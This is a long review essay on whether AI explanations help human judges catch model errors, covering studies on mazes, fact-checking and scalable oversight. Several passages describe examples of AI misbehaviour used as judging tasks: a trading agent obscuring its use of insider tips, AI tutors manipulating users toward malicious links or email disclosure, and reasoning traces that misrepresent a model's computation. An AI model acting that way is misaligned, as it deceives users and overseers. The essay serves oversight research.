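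The gains of 2 and 5 points assume that Avery and Blake are as accurate on the model's errors as on everything else. If the model were right only on images that Avery would have recognised anyway, Avery would gain nothing.

### Explanations compared with confidence scores

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on cases where the model was about as accurate as people had been in pilot studies. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer multiple-choice logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

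| Task | Cases per person | People in pilot | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87 | 84 |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85 | 84 |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 67 | 65 |

Each condition had about 100 people after exclusions. One group worked alone, and another saw the model's answer with a confidence score. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. Some saw reasons for the model's answer only, some always saw reasons for its two most likely answers, and some saw reasons for the second answer only when the model's confidence was low. After every case, participants learned whether they were right, and they earned more for accuracy.

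Even without an explanation, people who saw the model's answer and confidence score did better than people alone or the model alone in all three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the model scored 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence score got 89%. They scored 88% when highlights for the model's answer were added. Adding an explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy in any task, and highlights hand-picked by a researcher did no better than automatic ones.

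On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, when the model was wrong, people who saw this explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the model's confidence.

These results fit the theory in one respect, since highlighted words in a review are the standard example of an explanation that people can't use to verify the answer. But the results also show that complementary performance doesn't require verification. A confidence score doesn't establish whether a particular answer is right, but apparently it helped people decide well enough which answers to doubt. The theory can therefore cover only what explanations add, not everything that determines when people and models do well together.

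The LSAT arguments are harder to classify. A careful reader could presumably check an argument against the question it addressed. But the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so checking meant looking for a flaw in an argument designed to sound convincing. Only about 2% of LSAT participants described using the arguments to check the model's answers. Bansal and colleagues suggest that checking took more effort in the LSAT task than in the review tasks.

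### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from it. They suggest that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to check it.

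They tested this in five experiments with 731 crowdworkers. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, except in one experiment that added an extra wrong suggestion. Participants who got explanations usually saw the path to the suggested exit drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The table gives the main results for overreliance.

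| Comparison | Maze size | Acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn path or answer only | 10 × 10 | No detectable difference |
| Drawn path or answer only | 25 × 25 | No detectable difference |
| Drawn path or answer only | 50 × 50 | Lower with the path |
| Drawn path or written directions | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Lower with the drawn path |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct answer | 50 × 50 | Lower with the larger bonus |

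In the largest mazes, seeing the drawn path also made people more accurate than seeing the answer alone. This result came from an exploratory analysis, but a clear benefit over showing only the answer is rare in this literature. The result for medium mazes is less certain than it appears in the table, because estimated accuracy was higher with the path and the interval was wide.

The most informative comparison is between the drawn path and written directions. A list such as "left, up, right" describes the same path as the drawing, so any difference in results must come from how much work each takes to use. People given the written directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation. People can therefore fail to check an answer even when they have the information to do so.

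The effect of the bonus also fits the account. If the model is wrong one time in five, correcting every error earns a person an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher bonus rate, and 0.2 cents at the lower one. In the last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much pay people would give up to have the explanation. Out of 100 credits, people gave up about 17 more for a drawn path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.

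In a small exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer when the error is obvious, but the display isn't realistic, because software that can detect the crossing could withdraw the answer instead.

The experiments also made checking more conclusive than it usually is. The path was always legal when the suggestion was right, so a broken path meant the exit was wrong. Real models can justify a right answer badly, and people who reject those answers would lose some of the benefit. Vasconcelos and colleagues doubt whether the results extend to word highlights, uncertain outcomes or high-stakes work. They mention clinicians who had no time to study feature-based explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical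 validation.

### A table of 29 results

Fok and Weld support their theory with a 29-row table of earlier research, one row for each combination of study and task. In 21 rows, they judged that the explanation didn't enable verification, and they found no complementary performance. In five rows, they found both verification and complementary performance. These rows covered trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people worked on interactively with a language model. The other three rows are the review and LSAT tasks of Bansal and colleagues and an image task with similar examples. In these tasks, people achieved complementary performance even though the explanations didn't enable verification, but they also achieved it when shown only the model's answers and confidence scores.

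Without those three rows, verification and complementary performance match perfectly. If the rows were independent, a perfect match would occur by chance about once in 66,000 times. But Fok and Weld give no scoring rule and mention no independent raters. Knowing which studies had succeeded may have influenced their ratings, which makes the match less convincing.

Some of the ratings are debatable. For example, two rows involve multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld judged that the written arguments in the unsuccessful study did not let people verify the answer, while the interactive ones in the successful study did. Perhaps a conversation lets people ask for the evidence they need. But a rater who didn't know the results might still have put both studies in the same category.

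The ratings of complementary performance are also uncertain. Fok and Weld credit Feng and Boyd-Graber's Quizbowl experiment with complementary performance, but Bansal and colleagues, who include both Fok and Weld, had earlier listed it among those that did not achieve it, noting that the model outperformed top trivia players. The maze experiments had no group that worked alone throughout, and their main comparisons were between kinds of assistance. They show that a drawn path can reduce overreliance, but this does not show that people and the AI together outperform either alone.

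Even if every rating were correct, the table could not isolate the effect of verification. Seventeen of the 21 unsuccessful rows used feature importance, and none of the five successful ones did. The successful tasks were all puzzles or questions with definite answers, while many of the unsuccessful ones were predictions about people. The kind of explanation or task could therefore account for the pattern. Complementary performance also doesn't show what an explanation adds.

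### Can an explanation help without verifying anything?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the theory. They argue that verifiability matters only when an explanation directly reveals the truth, and that the theory overlooks explanations that help people use other information better. Their example is a summary of the model's accuracy that is the same for every case. It can't verify any particular answer, but if it shows that the model is unreliable, people may rely more on their private information. A shopper who heard the gearbox grinding might trust that evidence over a model known to be right only 55% of the time. Similar past cases may be another exception, since they helped people in the think-aloud study doubt the model's answers without showing them the right ones.

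An explanation can also raise accuracy without verifying anything, simply by making people agree more often with a good model.

Fok and Weld say that verification is a matter of degree, so they could reply that any reason for doubt verifies the answer a little. Their theory would then cover the accuracy summary and the similar cases. But if everything that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones counts as verification, the theory is nearly circular. Researchers can use it to predict when explanations will help only if they can measure verifiability separately from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

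Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose such a measure for language models. Judges say whether an answer is correct, either from the question and answer alone or with the model's written justification as well. The researchers sort the cases into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether judges could tell without the justification. The score is the average, over these groups, of how often judges with the justification reach the correct verdict:

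score = ¼ × (sum of the four groups' rates of correct verdicts).

Someone who accepts every answer scores 0.5 no matter how accurate the model is, so an explanation can't produce a high score just by persuading people to trust a good model.

In a small test, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The justifications contained the steps of the solution, but the students could already judge most of the answers without them. This resembles the result for the easy mazes, where people could check the explanation but it saved them little work.

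Zhu and colleagues used language models as judges in their larger comparisons, so those results are only indirect evidence about people. Among seven models, the most accurate ones tended to get the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because judges missed more of their errors. Rewriting justifications in a simpler or more structured style had inconsistent effects. On factual questions, adding an outside fact-checker's notes about doubtful claims raised the scores of all three models tested by 0.03 to 0.09. Chen, Feng and colleagues had similarly recommended adding information that doesn't come from the model being explained.

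### How much must the person know?

Checking an answer requires some knowledge. A person tracing a path through a maze must know that it can't cross a wall, and a person reading a quoted passage must understand the question and the source. Fok and Weld therefore agree with Chen, Feng and colleagues that explanations depend on task-specific intuition. But the person only needs to know enough to recognise a solution. Someone who would take an hour to solve a maze can spot a bad path in a minute, without any knowledge that the model lacks.

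Fok and Weld draw a parallel with psychologists' research on groups. A group needs only one member to solve a mathematical problem, provided that member can demonstrate the answer to the others. The others must know enough to recognise a correct solution, even if they couldn't have found it. Matters of taste allow no such demonstration, and Fok and Weld place loan decisions and predictions of reoffending nearer to those. The comparison is loose, because a borrower eventually repays or defaults. People can't verify such predictions in time to decide, but they can find out later which were right and learn from them.

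The theory therefore differs from the idea that explanations help only when people know something the model doesn't. The maze participants needed no special knowledge, and the drawn path still helped them in the largest mazes. Conversely, a doctor may know a lot about a patient that a model doesn't and still be unable to check a prediction of how the patient will be in a year.

When an explanation lets people check a model's answers, a distribution shift can make it more valuable because there are more errors to catch. The check can still work after the shift, since a path that crosses a wall is illegal in any maze, even one unlike the training mazes. If an explanation lets people correct an additional 40% of a model's errors without losing any right answers, it adds 8 percentage points of accuracy when the model is 80% accurate and 20 points when a shift reduces that to 50%. Coloured attributes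 like those in Liu and colleagues' recidivism tasks don't let people check answers this way, so under this theory a shift gives people no better way to use them.

A shift can also make the check itself unreliable. Suppose a model names a company's chief executive and quotes a page on the company's website. If the company has since appointed someone else, a reader who trusts the old page will confirm a wrong answer. People are safe from this error only if they know that the evidence is still accurate.

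### A proof that nobody has read

A recent mathematical proof is an extreme example of an answer that people can verify without understanding the explanation. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so there was no paper for people to read. The next day, the communities around Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis.

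Their checks matched four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on the Xena blog eight days earlier, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the formal statement mean the same as the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it exploit a bug in the core of Lean? People can answer all four without following the argument. As with the maze, the check is one-sided, because a proof that fails to compile doesn't show that the theorem is false.

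Some mathematicians and philosophers want more from a proof than verification. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". For Friedman, knowing that a result is true means studying it and becoming personally convinced. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight.

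These are good reasons to want a readable proof, but someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can do without one. They still rely on Lean as an authority, but Lean checks every proof by the same rules, so they don't have to trust the model that wrote this one.

However, once a computer can check the answer, people can add little to the decision to accept it. This is also true of the mazes, since a short program could trace each path and reject any that crossed a wall. People are more useful for checks that are easy for them but hard to program, such as deciding whether a quoted passage answers a question, or whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

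## Do these conditions hold for people who judge language models' work?

Computers can check formal proofs, but no program can settle whether a chatbot misled its user or a robot's plan is safe. Developers of language models therefore ask people to judge such outputs, and use the judgements to train and evaluate the models. When the judges make mistakes, training can reward work that only looks good. This risk grows as models produce longer and more complex work, which many judges couldn't have produced themselves. Researchers in scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, look for ways AI can help people judge such work.

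Explanations in this setting are usually prose. Unlike coloured attributes, prose can contain facts that readers can look up, which should make some answers easier to check. It can also sound convincing when it is wrong, and it need not describe how the model reached its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that even a reasoning trace, the working a model writes before it answers, may not faithfully represent the computation behind the answer. Under Fok and Weld's theory, faithfulness doesn't matter as long as the text helps people confirm the answer, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether the model took a particular fact into account.

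Distribution shift is hard to study with general-purpose language models because few outsiders can inspect the vast collection of text they learn from. The main experiments instead vary the help people receive, so they mostly provide evidence about what people know that the model doesn't and whether people can check its answers.

### People and models make different mistakes

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled what they believe is the largest set of safety-related judging tasks, with 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items, raters decided whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously, or whether a household robot should carry out a task. Others were reasoning puzzles, pairs of replies from which raters picked the one a user had preferred, and questions about facts, culture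 or bias.

The researchers recruited 416 raters online, who gave 35,613 judgements. Each item received three judgements without assistance and three with each of two kinds of assistance. The researchers took the most common answer in each set of three as the people's answer.

Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%, but they often succeeded on different items. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, while Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%. People were right and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, was wrong on a similar share of items, 13.2%.

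People also added more than a second model would have. On the 3,163 items kept for testing, always choosing the better of Sonnet's answer and the people's would have given the right answer 79.1% of the time. Doing the same with Sonnet and Gemini would have given it only 74.9% of the time, because the two models' errors overlapped more.

Some of the 12.7% must be due to luck, because many of these questions have only two possible answers. The figure is therefore not the share of items on which people knew something that Sonnet didn't.

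### Two ways of helping the raters

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of assistance from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The first kind shows raters several possible answers, each with a short rationale. In the original version, GPT-5-mini gave its two most likely answers. Raters tended to favour the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. Shi and colleagues therefore showed three answers from Sonnet in random order and hid the model's confidence in each.

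The second kind, iterative subtask delegation, splits a question into parts. Gemini fills in the parts it can answer with high confidence, and the rater answers the rest and can edit what Gemini wrote. Gemini then either splits the unresolved parts further or combines everything into a final response for the rater to review.

In the original version, the subtasks could leave out the question altogether. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, and none of them asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With this assistance, the final answer was wrong on every deception item in the test. In response, Shi and colleagues made the model state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it.

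### How assistance reduced useful corrections

Overall, the assistance seemed to do very little. Accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7% with the candidate answers and to 64.5% with the subtasks. The results look different when the items that the model got right are separated from those it got wrong. In the following table, q1 is people's accuracy when the model, answering alone, is right, and q0 is their accuracy when it is wrong. Figures are percentages, and changes are in percentage points.

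| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy, a | 65.3 | 63.4 |
| Change in q1 | +7.3 | +11.5 |
| q0 without assistance | 36.7 | 36.2 |
| q0 with assistance | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Change in overall accuracy | −0.8 | +2.0 |

By the earlier formula, the overall effects are:

candidate answers: 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8

subtasks: 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 ≈ +2.0.

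People lost around two-fifths of their correct answers on the items the model got wrong. They made up for this loss on the larger group of items the model got right, where their help was least needed. If the changes in q1 and q0 stayed the same, the candidate answers would raise overall accuracy with any model that is more than about 69% accurate.

Losing people's corrections is a particular problem for oversight, because developers can get the model's own opinion without asking anybody. With candidate answers, the share of items on which people were right and Sonnet was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either people or Sonnet had it would therefore have been right about 72% of the time, down from 78%. On detailed plans that were unsafe for a household robot to carry out, people were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with candidate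 answers and 84.9% with subtasks. They became more accurate on safe plans, so the assistance seems to have made them more willing to approve plans, whether or not they were safe.

### What the assisted raters saw

Offering alternatives did little to make raters question the model's top answer. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the right one, raters choosing from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the pairs of replies. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't deferring to it. The rationale for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive, or the same features of the question may have misled both the raters and the model.

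In one deception question, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly. The reference answer was that this was not deceptive, because the agent had disclosed the tips' role. All three unassisted raters agreed. Sonnet offered an argument for each side, including that the agent was trying to obscure the real basis for the trade. All three assisted raters then called the message deceptive, though they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters. Their answer is defensible, and a few other reference answers in the study are also debatable.

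In another case, a user asked whether music could have harmful effects. One of the two replies ended with a question about whether these effects resembled something in a film the user had watched. Sonnet's rationale included the objection that the film seemed out of place without earlier context. The objection was sensible given the text on the screen, but the user had preferred this reply, perhaps because the film had already come up in the conversation. Neither the model nor the raters had access to the earlier conversation. The three unassisted raters still picked the reply the user preferred, while all three raters who saw the rationale picked the other.

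The subtasks sometimes failed in a different way. One question asked for a Danish film director born 24 years after one person and 60 years after another. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only its answers to the subtasks. Each rater started searching from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each ended up with a different wrong director.

The subtasks were supposed to direct people's effort to the parts that were difficult for the model, but there were often none. On the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing blank for the rater. Raters mostly reviewed the model's answers, much as participants in earlier experiments did.

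### How much of this is due to explanations?

Shi and colleagues had no group that saw the candidate answers without the rationales, so the study can't show whether the rationales increased or reduced overreliance.

The comparison between assisted and unassisted people is also observational. The researchers collected the conditions in separate studies during July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that they assigned raters at random. In some tasks, very few people supplied the unassisted judgements. Just 11 raters supplied all the unassisted judgements for the 640 robot tasks, so part of the apparent decline on unsafe plans could come from those 11 being unusually careful. A difference between raters is less likely to explain the whole result, which appeared with both kinds of assistance in eight pooled datasets.

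Bad advice explains some of the loss. Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when they answered the factual and cultural questions by themselves, but not when they assisted raters. On the factual questions, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers. Raters who accepted a wrong candidate answer to these questions were sometimes following worse advice than Sonnet would have given with web search.

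Assistance doesn't always reduce the number of errors that people catch. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested their form of assistance on 122 questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. With two candidate answers, individual raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% when the model was right, and from 19.3% to 24.6% when it was wrong. The second change could easily be chance, but accuracy certainly didn't fall much. It was already too low on those questions to fall far, and the second candidate was sometimes the right answer. Even so, about two-thirds of the overall gain came from questions that the model had answered correctly.

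### Explanations compared with sources

Comparing explanations with another kind of help is a better test of what explanations do. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, when ChatGPT was still new. They asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, which other people had written from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. ChatGPT's explanations included its verdict, which was correct for 78% of the claims.

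The table shows people's accuracy, in percent, depending on whether ChatGPT's explanation had reached the right verdict.

| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61 | 49 |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87 | 35 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both verdicts | 73 | 56 |
| Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |

Overall, people who read the explanation did about as well as those who read the passages (74% and 73%), and they took 1.0 minutes per claim instead of 2.5. But the similar averages depended on ChatGPT's accuracy. People who read the explanation scored 8 points higher than those who read the passages when the explanation was right, and 19 points lower when it was wrong. By the calculation used above, the explanation would be the worse option with a model less than about 70% accurate.

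Showing people arguments for both verdicts reduced overreliance but also made them less accurate when the ordinary explanation was right. ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a false claim by inventing a fact. For example, it defended the claim that a baseball manager ranked third in career wins by stating that he did, although he ranked fifth. Showing people the explanation along with the passages was not significantly better than showing them the passages alone.

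People who correctly rejected ChatGPT's explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected the claim that a man died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave details that confirmed it. A reader could correct the verdict from the text without knowing anything about the man. When people rejected a correct explanation, they were most often guessing or relying on personal knowledge. One person relied on a false memory from a tour of Alcatraz.

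### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, separated the parts of an explanation more finely. People checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. The researchers' AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individuals working alone.

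The researchers focused on 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. Selecting these cases lowers the model's accuracy more than people's, which is one of the effects expected from a distribution shift. The researchers then showed different parts of the AI's output to separate groups of about 70 raters.

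The only display that significantly improved overall accuracy showed search results and the selected quotations, without the reasoning or the verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, raters who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%. The second difference could easily be due to chance, but the evidence did no detectable harm.

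Raters who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, which cancelled out the gain. Showing the verdict alone did not produce significant overreliance, which suggests that the reasoning made the verdict more persuasive. However, Jain and colleagues compared each display with no assistance and did not test the verdict alone against the verdict with reasoning. One display can differ significantly from no assistance and the other not, even when the two displays have nearly the same effect.

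These results fit the theory about checking. A quotation from a web page gives the rater something from outside the model to compare with the sentence. Hiding the verdict may also have helped by leaving raters nothing to defer to. But that can't be the whole reason, because search results without the selected quotations also contained no verdict and made no detectable difference.

When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and the full display with the verdict and confidence score made people significantly less accurate. Unassisted accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Perhaps practised raters could already find good evidence themselves.

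Practice also makes the study's main success harder to interpret. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and unassisted people decided the rest, accuracy was 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when the people had evidence, but some of them had taken part before. In the later round, practised people without assistance brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, so the evidence may account for only part of the two-point gain.

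Dividing the work like this depends on the AI's confidence predicting its errors well. It did for Jain and colleagues' fact-checker, but largely didn't for the models in the broader studies. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gained only 0.4 points over their model alone, and on deception tasks the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and source of human answers. On average, even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

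### Reading a model's reasoning for errors

Perhaps people would catch more mistakes if they could follow the model's reasoning from start to finish. The written reasons in the used-car and tutoring experiments did not help people tell good advice from bad, but those were short justifications of an answer. Reasoning traces contain intermediate steps, and a reader might spot a mistake in any of them.

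*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared traces, summaries of traces and explanations written after the answer, with participants who could not verify the solution. The traces and the later explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. Only "dual explanations", as the study calls them, made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The name suggests that these argue both for and against the answer. If so, they worked better than the two-sided arguments that Si and colleagues tested, which reduced overreliance but led to more mistakes elsewhere.

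The theory about checking mainly requires that people can verify the trace. In this setting they couldn't, so the trace only gave them a longer argument for the answer. The result doesn't rule out a benefit for a programmer who can run each step of the code that a model describes.

People also find some flaws in reasoning more easily than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) introduced errors into chains of reasoning about images and asked people to find them. Participants had more trouble noticing a missing premise than an inconsistency or a fabricated detail. Six AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had the most trouble with missing premises when given the same task.

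Readers need prior knowledge more for noticing omissions than for noticing inconsistencies or fabricated details. They can see an inconsistency in the text itself and check a fabricated detail against the image, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. This also limits how much a second model can help as a checker, since it may miss the same omissions as the person it is helping.

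Sources seem more useful than further explanation. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Verifiable sources reduced overreliance on incorrect answers and supported appropriate reliance on correct ones. The study also identified inconsistencies in a model's output as a sign of unreliability, which fits the contradictions people had noticed in ChatGPT's explanations.

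### Does the human advantage shrink as models improve?

A better model leaves people fewer mistakes to correct. If it stops making the obvious mistakes first, people may also be right on a smaller share of those that remain. Shi and colleagues compared the same unassisted people with both Sonnet and a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, so their results allow a rough check of both effects. The table shows percentages for six of the eight datasets.

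| Task | People right, Qwen wrong | People right, Sonnet wrong | Share of Qwen's errors people got right | Share of Sonnet's errors people got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply a user preferred | 21 | 17 | 36 | 36 |
| Deceptive messages | 17 | 15 | 27 | 28 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 16 | 11 | 27 | 22 |
| Cultural knowledge | 20 | 11 | 52 | 40 |
| Household robot tasks | 14 | 10 | 60 | 46 |
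| Suspicious agents | 20 | 16 | 55 | 51 |

People could correct Sonnet on a smaller share of all items than Gemini Flash on every dataset, including the two that the table leaves out. On users' preferences and deceptive messages, this was only because Sonnet made fewer errors, since people were right on about the same share of each model's errors. On cultural knowledge and robot tasks, people were also right on a smaller share of Sonnet's errors, so a better model seems to disproportionately avoid the errors that people can catch. However, this is only one pair of models from different developers, and neither was its developer's strongest.

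Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of their items, and the later study by Shi and colleagues found 12.7%. Comparing these figures to conclude that the human advantage grew would be misleading, because Shi and colleagues accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected several datasets because models left almost no errors to correct. On one rejected test, spotting hidden backdoors in code, the screening model was 95.8% accurate.

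Some of the remaining human advantages look easy to remove. On the cultural questions, raters marked each of four answers as true or false, and about 93% of the questions had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked several answers as true and people disagreed with it, people were right in 96 cases and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true and people disagreed, Sonnet was right in 133 cases and people in 20. A developer could probably remove much of this human advantage by telling the model that usually only one answer is true.

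Other advantages depend partly on how readily people and models judge a task unsafe or a report deceptive. With explicitly described robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 that people accepted. People's greater caution is useful when an unsafe plan could do serious harm, but a developer could make the model more cautious too. With reports about insider trading, Sonnet was quicker to judge the agent deceptive. It did so wrongly in 31 cases that people classified correctly, and the reverse happened in 2.

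In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' conversations with manipulative AI tutors, people caught social manipulation that the model missed, such as attempts to coax a researcher's email address out of a user, but they missed technical threats that the model caught, such as suspicious links presented as educational resources. The knowledge condition fits these cases better than a difference in caution does, because people have long experience of being manipulated by others. But there were few conversations, and nobody tested whether an explanation would help people apply that experience.

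*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has overtaken documented expert performance on well-specified tasks with answers that researchers can evaluate. People keep measurable advantages in areas such as genuine novelty, reliability over long tasks and calibration (knowing how likely one is to be right). Experiments on oversight need reference answers, so they mostly use the well-specified tasks on which people are losing their lead. Their results may therefore understate what people could contribute to judging a months-long research project, though such a project would also be much harder to check.

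The raters' knowledge may matter as much as the model's progress. Both broad studies recruited people online, and Xu, Dahmani and colleagues caution that domain experts might have produced a very different result on their graduate-level science questions. The online raters were right on 44% of those questions, and GPT-5-mini was right on 68%. A chemist might know which step is missing from a synthesis, and so could catch the kind of omission that readers and models both tend to overlook.
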